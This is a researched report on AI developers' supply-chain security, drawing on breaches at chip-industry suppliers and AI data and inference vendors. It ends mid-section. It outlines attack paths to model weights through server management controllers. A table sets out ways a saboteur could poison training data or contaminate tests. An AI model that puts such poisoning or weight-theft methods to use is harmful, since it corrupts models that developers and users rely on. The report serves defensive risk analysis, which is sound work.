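# AI developers' exposure through their suppliers, judged from breaches in the chip industry

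## How suppliers come to hold a company's secrets

Supplier exposure is the harm a company can suffer when an attack or failure hits one of its suppliers. A supplier is anyone outside the company who sells it goods or services, including individual contractors and cloud storage hosts. In November 2026, for example, TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and others, said that leaked staff records matched data it kept with a cloud provider (Greig, *TSMC confirms employee data breach tied to cloud service provider*, 2026). AI developers, the companies that train their own large models, also buy much of what they need from outside suppliers. Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach in April 2026 (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026).

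To do its job, a supplier needs some of the customer's information or some access to the customer's machines, and it often gets both. Some of what it gets is unnecessary, and the customer can take that back, but the supplier can't provide the service without the rest.

### What chip companies hand over

Many companies work on each chip. Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no chip factories. TSMC manufactures the chips, Applied Materials builds the machines inside the factories, and other companies test the finished chips and mount them on boards. Most of these companies are both suppliers and customers. The trade association SEMI describes the supply chain as a web of thousands of contributors. Its *Breaking Point* collects examples of problems from industry experts, including hijacked vendor accounts, insecure channels for remote maintenance, and leaks from design partners.

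A systems integrator installs and configures servers, networks and software for a customer, so it has to know which software goes on which machine, what the default accounts are, and how the machines find one another. Kinmax, an integrator whose services range from networking and storage to database management, held files of such settings for TSMC and other customers, and attackers stole some of them in 2023, according to The Record's *Semiconductor giant says IT supplier was attacked; LockBit makes related claims* (2023). An attacker would want a settings file as a guide to the customer's machines, although it contains no chip design. The file is less useful the more the customer changes the settings before putting the machines to use.

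Equipment makers need more information. To deliver on time, a company that builds machines for etching or measuring silicon wafers has to know when its customer will open a new production line and how many machines the line will need. It also writes the machines' software and services the machines for years. The servicing probably creates the largest exposure. SEMI's *Securing Fab Data* (2026) summarises a talk by NY CREATES, a chip research organisation in New York, on data security in chip factories, or fabs. The speakers said that vendors often need high-level access to maintain, calibrate or repair a machine, but that they frequently have more access than the work requires and the fab sees little of what they do with it. The data that chipmakers guard most closely are nearby, such as process recipes (the exact settings for each manufacturing step) and yield models, which predict what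 share of the chips will work.

A breach at an equipment maker does not always expose its customers' property, though. Advantest, which makes chip-testing machines, found that its attackers had taken personal information, as Kovacs reported in *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After Ransomware Attack* (2026).

A contract manufacturer builds boards, servers or devices to another company's design, so it needs that company's schematics (wiring diagrams), parts lists, test procedures and firmware (the built-in software that starts a device and controls its hardware). It receives much of this under a confidentiality agreement, months before the product is public. Board partners, which build graphics cards around an Nvidia or AMD chip and sell them under their own names, need similar documents from the chip designer.

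A 2026 breach at Tata Electronics, which assembles iPhones in India, showed how much of a manufacturer's data can belong to its customers. The company confirmed the breach in June, weeks after an extortion group had offered its records for sale, according to *Apple's global assembly partners hit by wave of ransomware* (Hsiao, 2026). *The Tata Electronics leak is overwhelmingly an Apple data set* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that an index of the leaked files showed they were overwhelmingly Apple's. The mix of customer data and other data varies between breaches. Foxconn, a larger manufacturer, confirmed in December 2026 that attackers had broken into some of its servers. The group responsible claimed to have 55 gigabytes of employee and supplier data, a figure that *Foxconn Confirms Server Hack Amid $15 Million Extortion Attempt* (Kovacs, 2026) attributes to the group alone.

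According to the NY CREATES speakers, many fabs have no accurate record of where their sensitive data are stored or which vendors can open them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chip Manufacturing Against Growing Cyber Threats* calls security at some smaller suppliers "primitive at best" and cites an estimate that suppliers introduce more than half of all security threats. Threats are hard to count, so the estimate is better evidence of how worried the industry is than of the true share.

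### What AI developers hand over

An AI developer's secrets come in different forms. A memo by the Atlantic Council (2025), a Washington think tank, breaks the AI data supply chain into parts that include training data, test data, model architectures, the interfaces through which other programs use a model, and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they make up the model together with the code that runs them. Under the memo's approach, a developer asks who supplies each part and what security that supplier has.

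Data vendors produce, label or store training and test data, and some analyse the developer's user data. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to write or judge material that models learn from. The experts need instructions, so the developer has to tell the vendor which skills it wants to improve and what a good answer looks like. A competitor could learn a good deal from those instructions alone. Developers routinely use such vendors. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, quotes Anthropic's statement that the training data for its Claude 4 models included work by data-labelling services and paid contractors. A vendor's staff can also damage the product. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* gives the example of a person who mislabels some of the images for an abuse detector, which changes what the detector catches.

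About 50,000 contractors had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms, where people converse with a model or rate its answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The article draws on a risk report that Anthropic published that August. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. Each contractor had little more than a login and a set of tasks. But for eleven months the models they used ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons, which gave them access that the public did not have.

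Outside testers receive a developer's secrets so that they can check its claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and a version of the text with five passages that the public version leaves out. A tester may also work for several competing developers, which makes it a shared supplier, and a single breach there can reach them all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly all used the same testing vendor (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*).

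Cloud providers rent out the machines on which developers train and run their models, which puts the weights on a supplier's premises. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) names 19 outside companies that handle its business customers' data. Six of them provide cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras. Other companies on the list run customer support, store data for analysis, review flagged content or manage logins. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* names three of the six as providers of computing to Anthropic too, and one of them, Google, trains competing models.

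The list is a poor measure of exposure because it can both understate and overstate it. It covers only customer data, so Mercor does not appear on it, and it includes services that many customers never switch on. One example is WorkOS, a login-management company that handles data only for those OpenAI customers that choose to use it. WorkOS disclosed a hack in November 2026, as Arghire reported in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026).

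An inference provider runs AI models for paying customers on its own or rented machines. Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, said that attackers took billing records, datasets and credentials from it in October 2026 (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Its access to customers' systems mattered as much as the data it held. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises what three customers reported. The workspace company Notion said the exposed data included transcripts of chats with its AI assistant. Uber said the attacker used Fireworks' valid login to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. The coding company Cursor said it had issued Fireworks a key that opened a store of records from its coding agents.

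Suppliers of ordinary office and programming software also hold secrets. The techniques behind a developer's models turn up in code, documents and conversations, so *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), counts Slack, GitHub and Notion among the vendors that matter, along with security tools that can read a company's code. Some tools also hold customers' keys to the models. A breach of the web console of OpenCode, a coding tool, may have exposed its users' keys to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026). A thief with one of those keys can run the model on the customer's account, which is a much smaller loss to the developer than theft of the model itself.

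Server makers know which machines a developer has ordered, when they will arrive and what firmware they run. An attacker could also tamper with the hardware at the server maker before delivery. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought such tampering was far harder for a weak attacker than planting malicious code in open-source software, because it requires physical access or a foothold in manufacturing.

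| Supplier | What it holds or can reach | What a breach there could expose or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Systems integrator (chips) | Server settings, network layouts, customer names | A guide to the customer's machines; new installations |
| Equipment maker (chips) | Production schedules, tool software, service logins | Expansion plans, process recipes; deliveries and repairs |
| Contract manufacturer or board partner (chips) | Schematics, firmware, confidential documents | Unreleased products, firmware flaws; shipments |
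| Data vendor (AI) | Training and test data, grading instructions, workers' records, sometimes user data | Research priorities, personal records; the supply of new data |
| Individual contractor (AI) | Task instructions, a login to a model | Models or settings closed to the public |
| Outside tester (AI) | Unpublished documents, sometimes early access to models | Withheld findings, unreleased models; launches that wait for a test |
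| Cloud provider (AI) | Model weights, training code and user data on rented machines | The model itself, users' conversations; training and public service |
| Inference provider (AI) | Customers' datasets, billing records, credentials | Data in the customer's own cloud; products built on the hosted models |
| Software tool (AI) | Code, documents, staff conversations, keys | Research methods, paid use of models; engineers' daily work |
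| Server maker (AI) | Machine designs, firmware, delivery dates | Data-centre plans, altered hardware; new computing capacity |

### How a file reaches a leak site

In an invented example, an AI developer called Alder wants its model to answer medical questions better. It writes a guide to grading the answers and sends it to Birch, a data vendor that has hired doctors to do the grading. Birch saves the guide in storage rented from Cedar, a cloud company. Alder has no contract with Cedar and may never have heard of it. Cedar is Alder's fourth party, meaning a supplier of its supplier.

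An attacker tricks a Cedar employee into giving up a password, which is one kind of credential (any password, key or token that lets a person or program into a system). The attacker uses it to open Birch's storage, copies everything, and encrypts the originals so that Birch cannot read them. The attacker then demands money both to unlock the files and to keep the copies private, which is called double extortion. Good backups would let Birch restore its files but would not stop the attacker from publishing the copies. Birch refuses to pay, so the attacker names it on a leak site, a web page where an extortion group lists victims and threatens to publish their files. A week later anyone can download the grading guide, even though nobody ever broke into Alder.

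Real chains can be at least this long. Greig reports that Fireworks traced the attackers' entry in the second of its two October breaches to a cloud company that hosted its research machines. That host was a fourth party to Notion. If an AI developer had discussed its methods with Notion's AI assistant, Fireworks would have been the developer's fourth party, and the host would have been one step further removed. The developer is hypothetical, but the other companies in the chain are real. The data agreement between OpenAI and its suppliers accounts for such chains, using the term "subprocessor" for a company that handles personal data on behalf of another company that is itself handling it for someone else.

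### Five ways the harm reaches the customer

1. A thief steals a copy. The customer still has the original and has lost only its secrecy, which may matter less with time: a schematic is worth most before the product goes on sale.
2. An intruder, or a supplier's own worker, abuses access. The customer can end this by cancelling the credential, provided it notices. A few contractors at Anthropic's data vendors got hold of a key and used models outside their assigned work, and the path stayed open for several weeks, The Next Web reports. They took no weights.
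3. A thief takes a key or a model for good. A company can change a password in minutes. A signing key, the secret number that marks software as genuine so that devices will run it, is much harder to replace, because devices already sold go on trusting the old one. Model weights are worse still, since whoever has a copy and enough computing power can run the model indefinitely.
4. A supplier delivers bad code. The attacker hides a program in something that the customer installs willingly, such as an update or a free software library.
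5. A supplier stops working. This needs no theft at all. A factory without parts halts, and so does a chatbot without its cloud host.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead divide supply-chain attacks by how the attacker gets in: through equipment and services, vendors that have access to information, code that the developer builds into its own, or front companies that an intelligence service sets up to pose as suppliers or partners. They study the theft of knowledge, so they leave out outages. Sorting by the harm to the customer includes outages and separates losses that a company can repair from those it cannot. Front companies then need no category of their own, because their owners want a copy or access, as other intruders do.

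One attack can use several of these in turn. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library for connecting programs to AI models. The code was designed to harvest credentials. The extortion group Lapsus$ later claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. If the claim is true, the malicious code may have led to abused access and then to a stolen copy of the data. But Nolan found it unclear how the group had obtained the data, and Mercor did not answer questions about it.

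## Hardware documents and server details held by integrators and manufacturers

Files stolen from hardware suppliers vary widely in value. Kinmax lost installation settings that were of little use. Gigabyte lost firmware code in which researchers were still finding serious flaws two years later. Foxconn appears to have lost design documents for the kinds of server that run AI models, though it has not said what the attackers took.

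### Kinmax, 2023

Kinmax prepared its customers' systems in an engineering test area on its own network. On 29 June 2023 it discovered that an outside group had entered this area and taken installation files, according to a company statement printed by Neowin (2023). The files carried one customer's name, which Kinmax believed had attracted attackers hoping to reach that customer's sensitive information. Kinmax told the customer the same day, shut down the infected part of the network and called in an outside security team, which judged the rest of the network undamaged.

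Also on 29 June, the extortion group LockBit listed TSMC, not Kinmax, on its leak site and demanded $70 million. It first set a seven-day deadline, then extended it to 6 August, according to SecurityWeek's *TSMC Says Supplier Hacked After Ransomware Group Claims Attack on Chip Giant*. LockBit threatened to publish passwords and points of entry into TSMC's network if TSMC did not pay, CRN's *TSMC Blames Data Breach On Attack Against System Integrator* (2023) reported. A hacker with suspected ties to the group posted screenshots from which, according to TechRadar's *TSMC denies ransomware hack as gang demands multi-million dollar ransom*, one could conclude that the attackers had reached TSMC's own systems and held some of its passwords.

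TSMC confirmed much less. It said that information about the initial setup and configuration of servers had leaked from Kinmax, but that the incident had not affected TSMC's operations or compromised its customers' information, because it checks and adjusts every hardware component, including the security settings, before installing it. TSMC then stopped exchanging data with Kinmax.

The companies' account is probably close to the truth, although both had an interest in playing the breach down. Installation files often set an initial password for a new machine, so LockBit could have had real passwords that didn't work on any TSMC system. Neither company confirmed that the files contained passwords. The Record noted that the group's samples included a screen from VMware ESXi, which runs several virtual servers on one machine. Such software is common in the kind of test area an integrator would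 have.

The number of customers affected is less clear. Kinmax's letter of apology refers to "affected customers" in the plural, and an executive declined to give TechCrunch a number. Neowin lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Cisco among Kinmax's customers, but CRN describes them as technology vendors that Kinmax named as partners. That probably means Kinmax sold or installed their products, in which case it would not necessarily have held any of their settings.

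### What installation settings give an attacker

An attacker outside the customer's network can learn from an installation file how the customer names its machines and which software versions it runs, then look up known flaws in those versions. The attacker could also use the details to write a more convincing email to the staff who run the servers. An attacker already inside the network can use the file to skip some searching.

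Stolen server details do not give an attacker access on their own, because a server's address is useless to someone who can't reach the network, and a default password stops working once an administrator changes it. TSMC's checks therefore mattered more than anything Kinmax did after the theft.

Not every company is so careful, and carelessness with a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can do serious harm. The BMC is a small separate computer on the server's main board that lets administrators start, stop and reinstall the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. In December 2022 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *[Updated] Vulnerabilities in American Megatrends, Inc. MegaRAC Baseboard Management Controller software* (2022) warned that a widely used BMC program came with default credentials for an administrator account. Anyone who knew these credentials could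 take control of any BMC that still accepted them.

Weaknesses of this kind last a long time. Moore (2026), in *Lights Out*, scanned the public internet and found 40,634 machines that answered requests in an old protocol for managing servers. About 19 percent still accepted a login with no identity, a weakness that researchers published in 2013 and that owners can switch off. Management controllers should not be on the public internet, so these machines are almost by definition badly run. The scan therefore reveals little about large AI data centres, but it does show that some owners never change their servers' default settings.

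### Gigabyte, 2021

The Taiwanese company Gigabyte makes servers, graphics cards and motherboards. Intel, AMD and American Megatrends (AMI) give it confidential technical documents to help it design these products, according to TechPowerUp's *GIGABYTE Hacked, Attackers Threaten to Leak Confidential Intel, AMD, AMI Documents* (2021). AMI writes firmware for many manufacturers' boards, including the BMC program in the Singapore warning.

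In August 2021 attackers copied files from Gigabyte's network and encrypted the originals. Cimpanu (2021) reported in *Motherboard vendor GIGABYTE hit by RansomExx ransomware gang* that the company had confirmed the attack affected a few internal servers at its headquarters but not its production systems. The group, RansomExx, claimed to have 112 gigabytes of data and stressed in its threat that many of the files were covered by confidentiality agreements with Intel, AMD and AMI.

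RansomEXX showed four of the stolen documents as proof. BleepingComputer's *Computer hardware giant GIGABYTE hit by RansomEXX ransomware* identified them as an AMI debugging document, an Intel document on potential issues, an update schedule for a family of Intel processors, and an AMD revision guide. Board designers need to know about a processor's faults to work around them, but attackers can use some of the same information. The schedule would interest competitors most.

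RansomExx also listed an AMI code server among its sources. If that is true, the attackers may have used Gigabyte's access to AMI as well as the copies on Gigabyte's own machines. Later that month the group published the first part of the data. It included source code for an Intel management tool and confidential AMD documents, but apparently no login credentials, according to Laptop Mag's *AMD and Intel suffer from data leak in active Gigabyte ransomware attack* (2021).

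Such documents can leak from many places besides a board maker. When other confidential Intel files appeared online in 2020, Intel said they seemed to come from a portal it ran for customers and partners. It believed someone with access to the portal had downloaded and shared them, TweakTown reported.

The most serious consequence of the Gigabyte theft came later. In August 2022, a year after the attack, the firmware security company Eclypsium learned that the stolen archive was still online. The thieves had forgotten to link its last piece, and the download kept failing. Eclypsium guessed the missing file's name, put the archive together and confirmed that it was genuine. It then searched AMI's source code for flaws, because criminals might be doing the same. Eclypsium's *BMC&C* describes two flaws that the company disclosed in the summer of 2023, after disclosing five others earlier. Together,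 the two could let an attacker with network access to a server's management controller take control of it without a password.

AMI's code leaked through a breach of its customer Gigabyte, which held the code or could reach it. The flaws in the code affected server makers and cloud companies with no connection to Gigabyte. Eclypsium lists Nvidia, AMD, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Quanta among the manufacturers known to have used AMI's management software.

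The leak probably saved researchers time and helped them decide where to look. Eclypsium argued that other attackers with the same code could have developed working exploits within hours, as its own researchers had, but acknowledged that anyone could find the same flaws without the source code by taking apart the firmware that manufacturers distribute. Eclypsium had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting these flaws, and The Record's *Two new vulnerabilities found in popular baseboard software* repeated this.

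In March 2025 Eclypsium reported another flaw in AMI's management software. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* described it as similar to one of the pair from 2023. In June 2025, almost four years after the theft, the US government added it to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. Nothing shows that the attackers used Gigabyte's files, so the case is evidence of how long vulnerable software stays in use, but only weak evidence of what the leak did.

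### Foxconn, May 2026

Foxconn's case is the closest to AI. In early May 2026, a worker at one of its Wisconsin factories described Wi-Fi failures, dead computers and staff being sent home. Foxconn later confirmed that a cyberattack had hit some of its North American factories, which were returning to normal production (Greig, *Foxconn confirms cyberattack impacting North American factories*). Foxconn would not say how many factories were hit. It also declined to confirm whether the attackers had taken customers' information (Ticong, 2026, *Hackers Claim 11M Files Stolen From Foxconn, Supplier to Apple and Nvidia*).

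On 11 May an extortion group called Nitrogen claimed to have taken 8 terabytes in more than 11 million files, including confidential instructions and drawings from Intel, Apple, Google, Dell and Nvidia. The two numbers are at least consistent with each other, since they average about 0.7 megabytes per file, an ordinary size for a document or drawing. But Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon told CyberScoop (*Major tech manufacturer Foxconn confirms cyberattack hit North American factories*) that Nitrogen's recent claims lacked a working list of files and showed mostly older images, which raised the question of whether the group was exaggerating its thefts.

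Reporters at AppleInsider (2026) examined the first samples and found financial records from Foxconn's Houston site, documents on temperature sensors and circuit-board layouts, and what they called "network topology documentation" for AMD, Intel and Google projects. They found nothing clearly related to Apple's products.

The word "topology" then alarmed commentators. An analyst quoted in the same article took the papers to be maps of live infrastructure, which attackers could search for weak points in data centres around the world. The CyberSec Guru's *Nitrogen Ransomware Claims 8TB Theft from Foxconn's Wisconsin Plant* described the papers as network diagrams of Google and Intel data centres. In Security Magazine, a board member of a security company called the alleged theft of schematics and network topologies "a generational threat to the supply chain."

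The samples suggest that "topology" here means the wiring on a circuit board, which is much smaller than a data-centre network. The word refers to any pattern of connections, and electrical engineers use it for board wiring. AppleInsider links the papers to server processors, sockets and other components, and most of the sample seemed to come from Foxconn's electrical engineers. CPO Magazine's *Cyber Attack by Nitrogen Ransomware Hits Foxconn, Disrupting North American Operations* lists "I3C/I2C topologies" among the files. I2C and I3C are simple connections through which chips inside a machine exchange small amounts of data, such as temperature readings, which would also explain the sensor documents. A company that builds server boards needs all of this, but it has no obvious need for a map of Google's data-centre network.

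A second batch of samples, which AppleInsider (2026) analysed later, supports this reading. Nearly everything in it concerned servers:

- More than 30 confidential Apple documents, among them drawings of server parts from late 2025 and March 2026, and rack specifications from 2020 to 2023. The reporters thought they all appeared genuine.
- Nvidia papers on circuit-board fabrication and handling, with files on its Hopper and Blackwell eight-GPU systems and the compute trays of its GB200 and GB300 racks.
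- AMD's specifications for the board that carries its MI300X AI chips.
- A test document for a piece of Google server equipment, and board designs for an HPE server.
- Intel documents on debugging two of its server platforms, with details of their security layers.

The Apple drawings from March 2026 were about two months old when Nitrogen attacked, so the group had more than old images. Its claimed total of 8 terabytes remains unproven. The samples are a tiny part of that total, so the rest could include a data-centre map, but nobody who examined the files has described one in enough detail to support the claim that it exists.

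Apple's rack specifications are genuine but mundane. They cover dimensions, approved colours, maximum weights and instructions for levelling the feet, and AppleInsider judged them of little use to anyone without an Apple server. The Intel debugging papers are more worrying because they describe how engineers look inside a running system and what prevents others from doing so.

### What an AI server's builder has to know

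Foxconn is Nvidia's largest server manufacturer and hopes to win half the AI server market within two years, according to 每日经济新闻's *英伟达最大服务器代工厂，系统突遭攻击，黑客组织声称窃取了55GB敏感数据* (2026). The CyberSec Guru reported that Foxconn's Wisconsin plant had recently received $569 million to expand its production of AI servers and cloud equipment. Companies that manufacture for the chip industry therefore often manufacture for the AI industry too, and can keep documents about both kinds of customer in the same building.

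The information an AI developer gives its suppliers depends on whether it designs its own machines. Google designs its own, so its manufacturer needs rack dimensions and power and heat limits as well as the usual schematics and firmware. A developer that rents its machines tells its cloud host how much computing it wants, when, and how the machines should connect. The host or a server brand then deals with the manufacturer, which becomes the developer's fourth party. If the host buys a standard Nvidia system, most of the design documents belong to Nvidia and describe the same boards the developer's competitors use.

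An integrator's settings files are more specific to the customer than a board drawing and more useful for planning an attack. For an AI data centre, they could include the layout of the network that the management controllers use.

The periods in the table below are rough inferences from the three cases.

| Detail | Who needs it | How long it helps an attacker | What ends its use |
|---|---|---|---|
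| Default passwords and starting accounts | Integrator | Hours to years | Changing them before the server goes into use |
| Server names, addresses and network layout | Integrator, cloud host | Until the next redesign of the network | New layout; a separate network for management |
| Order sizes, delivery dates and sites | Server maker, cloud host | Months, and mostly to competitors | Delivery or a public announcement |
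| Board layouts and test procedures | Contract manufacturer | As long as the boards run; less time for a competitor | Replacing the servers |
| Rack sizes, weights and airflow | Contract manufacturer | Years, but of little use | Rarely worth the effort |
| Firmware code and lists of known faults | Board maker, firmware company | Years | A fix installed on every affected server |

Firmware details stay useful to attackers for so long partly because a fix passes through several companies. AMI repairs its firmware, each server maker adapts the repair to its own machines, and then the owner installs it. AMI patched the 2025 flaw in March of that year, and HPE and Lenovo followed with their own updates. But Eclypsium told The Hacker News (2025) that installing them is a "non-trivial exercise" that requires taking machines offline. The affected machines included the HPE Cray XD670, a server designed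 for training large AI models, and an owner in the middle of a long training run has reason to delay the update.

Suppliers also keep documents long after they need them. Apple's rack specifications were three to six years old when they appeared in Nitrogen's sample, and AppleInsider thought Apple had probably replaced the servers described in some of the other documents. When production ends, a customer can ask the supplier to return or delete such files. This takes little effort and leaves less for a thief to steal, but it isn't an option for a board still in production.

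### Whether an AI developer has lost details this way

No AI developer has confirmed the loss of infrastructure details through a hardware supplier. Google and Apple, which both train their own models, come closest, because documents about their servers appear in the Foxconn samples. Reporters judged the Apple papers genuine, but Foxconn would not discuss the data. Apple and the other companies that Nitrogen named did not answer CyberScoop's questions. The Google document concerns testing, and neither it nor the Apple papers describe how the companies train models. The reporters listed no papers from OpenAI or Anthropic. Both rent much of their computing, so stolen papers about their machines might carry only the name of a cloud host or Nvidia.

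Foxconn's December 2026 breach leaves open how exposed AI developers are through their suppliers. Foxconn said it saw no evidence of encryption and expected no material impact (Jones, 2026, *Foxconn confirms cyberattack following threat actor breach claim*). WhiteArmor, the group that claimed the attack, says it took less than one percent of the amount of data that Nitrogen claimed to have taken in May.

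### How far the chip cases apply to AI

To steal the model that runs on an AI server, an attacker with a stolen drawing of the server would still have to find a usable flaw in its firmware, reach the network that its management controller uses, take over the controller, and copy the weights without anyone noticing. Leaked documents help mostly with the first step. A good data centre can stop the attack at the second step by keeping management controllers on a separate network, as Eclypsium recommends, and at the last by watching for large data transfers.

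A firmware flaw can do more damage in an AI data centre than elsewhere. Eclypsium points out that data centres tend to standardise on particular hardware, so one flaw can affect thousands of machines, and a large AI training cluster is probably more uniform than most. An attacker who controls a server's management controller can also shut the server down repeatedly and lock out its administrators, which could stop training even if the attacker had no access to the weights.

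Finding flaws is also becoming easier. Moore used language models over several weeks to help reverse-engineer firmware from 40 vendors and confirmed 123 findings, working from the firmware itself rather than stolen source code. These tools make stolen files more useful to an attacker, who can search millions of them faster than before, but also less necessary when the firmware is already available. Both effects hurt companies that rely on keeping their server designs secret, though companies that can repair their machines quickly can benefit from the same tools.

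AI developers and cloud hosts can copy only part of TSMC's response to the Kinmax breach. Any of them can check and reconfigure a new server before using it, which is the easiest protection against the theft of installation settings. Cutting off the supplier is harder. TSMC could stop sending data to a local integrator the day it learned of the breach and still make chips, but a cloud host that stopped sending designs to Foxconn would soon have no new servers from the largest builder of Nvidia's machines. The other large builders have had break-ins too. Cimpanu's list of earlier ransomware victims in Taiwan includes Quanta and Compal.

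The chip cases support a fairly narrow warning that an AI developer should expect its server designs to leak eventually, and should arrange its data centres so that a leak does little harm. That means asking the cloud host who can reach the management controllers, how quickly it installs firmware patches and whether any default accounts remain after installation.

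## Training data, methods and user records held by data vendors

A data vendor's files can show how a developer trains its model, while leaked server drawings describe the machines the model runs on. The vendor's files often also include passports and interview videos from the people who help train the model. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) puts each leading developer's spending on this work at roughly $1 billion a year.

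### What the vendor receives and makes

Most of the vendors' work is for post-training, which follows a model's initial training on a vast amount of text. In one part, the model learns to imitate answers that experts have written. In another, called reinforcement learning, it attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

A computer can easily score software by checking whether it runs. Nobody has an equivalent test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write one. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a Mercor project where several hundred people did this work, including a former journalist given the pseudonym Katya. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours. Managers called the customer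 only "the client", so Katya never learned whose model she was training.

Mercor later gave her a different job, judging a chatbot's conversations with what seemed to be real users. Many appeared to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

Suppose that Alder, the invented developer from the earlier example, asks one of Birch's doctors to write a question about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner, and a list of criteria, or grading rules, for scoring the answers. An answer earns three points for warning about bleeding and two for suggesting a safer painkiller, but loses every point if it recommends a dangerous dose. Alder's model writes eight answers, a second model scores them against the rules, and training makes Alder's model more likely to give answers like those that scored five points. Alder pays the doctor once, but Alder or anyone who steals the rules can use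 them thousands of times.

In an older method, workers choose which of two answers they prefer. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, describes these preferences as a crude signal. A vote records which answer the worker preferred but not why, so a stolen file of votes probably reveals less about a developer's standards than a file of grading rules. But the file of votes also contains the answers, some of which may come from a model the developer has not released.

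Vendors also build reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks for the model and automatic scoring. Good material is expensive. Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour in an app, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). A complete recording of someone doing a work task can cost around 10,000 yuan.

Mercor also collects records about its workers. Katya did a video interview, agreed to a background check and had to install monitoring software on her computer.

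### What an outsider could do with it

| What the vendor holds | A rival could | An extortionist could | A saboteur could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | See which skills the developer wants to improve | Threaten to reveal its plans | Rewrite them, so that every worker makes the same mistake |
| Grading rules | Train its own model with them | Offer them to competitors | Change the points, or write bad answers that still score well |
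| Expert answers | Add them to its own training data | Sell them in batches | Slip in wrong answers |
| Comparisons of outputs | Learn where the model is weak | Publish embarrassing answers | Reverse some of the votes |
| Tests of unreleased models | Learn what is coming; train on the questions | Time a leak to spoil a launch | Get the answers into training data, so that scores rise without any gain in skill |
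| Users' conversations | Learn what people use the product for | Threaten the users or the developer | Do little, unless the developer trains on them |
| Workers' identity records | Recruit the best experts | Threaten or impersonate the workers | Log in as a trusted worker |

Sabotage is harder than theft, which requires only a copy of the files. A saboteur has to change the originals, or get a job producing them, and then get past the customer's checks. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers train a model with and without each supplier's data, compare the results, and permanently drop suppliers whose data does not help. This comparison should catch worthless data, but it would probably miss a few hundred records that change how the model handles one rare request, because they would hardly move the average score.

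The same article gives a reason to expect a lot of worthless data. It describes 5-million-yuan orders that pass through layers of subcontractors until the price per item falls to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The workers label the first 5 percent carefully and pad out the rest. Every subcontractor also needs the labeling instructions, so each layer adds a fourth party from which someone could steal them.

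### Mercor, 2026

Mercor confirmed the breach and its link to the poisoned LiteLLM library, but little else. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had moved quickly to contain the incident, that outside investigators were examining it, and that Mercor would communicate directly with customers and contractors.

Almost everything else about the stolen files comes from the attackers or from people suing Mercor. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) uses court filings and the hackers' statements to break down the claimed four terabytes into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The article also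 presents the total as Mercor's own finding, but it quotes no statement supporting this, and Nolan attributes the figure to Lapsus$.

The parts add up to a little over four terabytes, so the claim is at least consistent. If the breakdown is right, nearly three quarters of the stolen data was video and identity documents. The total would then be a poor guide to what AI developers lost, since grading rules are mostly text and take up very little space.

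It is also unclear who held the data. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* judged that the evidence pointed to TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, despite claims made under the Lapsus$ name. Both groups could be involved, since researchers at the security company Wiz thought they had begun working together.

#### What the customers lost

Mercor's customers included Google as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to The Next Web. Nolan wrote that reports of the breach compromising the customers' datasets and secret projects were unconfirmed. The Next Web, following Wired, wrote that the breach may have exposed how the customers select data, what rules they give labellers, and how they plan their training.

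A personal blog by ajing goes further, describing tasks, grading rules, model outputs and human judgments produced for several developers, including outputs from unreleased models. The blogger worked from published accounts of the leak, not from the stolen files, so the post does not independently confirm those accounts.

A Meta spokesman said the company had paused its work with Mercor and was investigating, according to a news report collected by BHRRC, an organisation that tracks companies' human rights records. The pause had no end date. OpenAI kept its projects running. Its spokesperson said the breach did not affect OpenAI's user data, but the company was reviewing whether its proprietary datasets were exposed, Benzinga reported. Anthropic declined to comment, although GRC Report listed it among the companies reviewing their exposure. No customer said in these statements that it had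 lost training material.

#### The workers and the lawsuits

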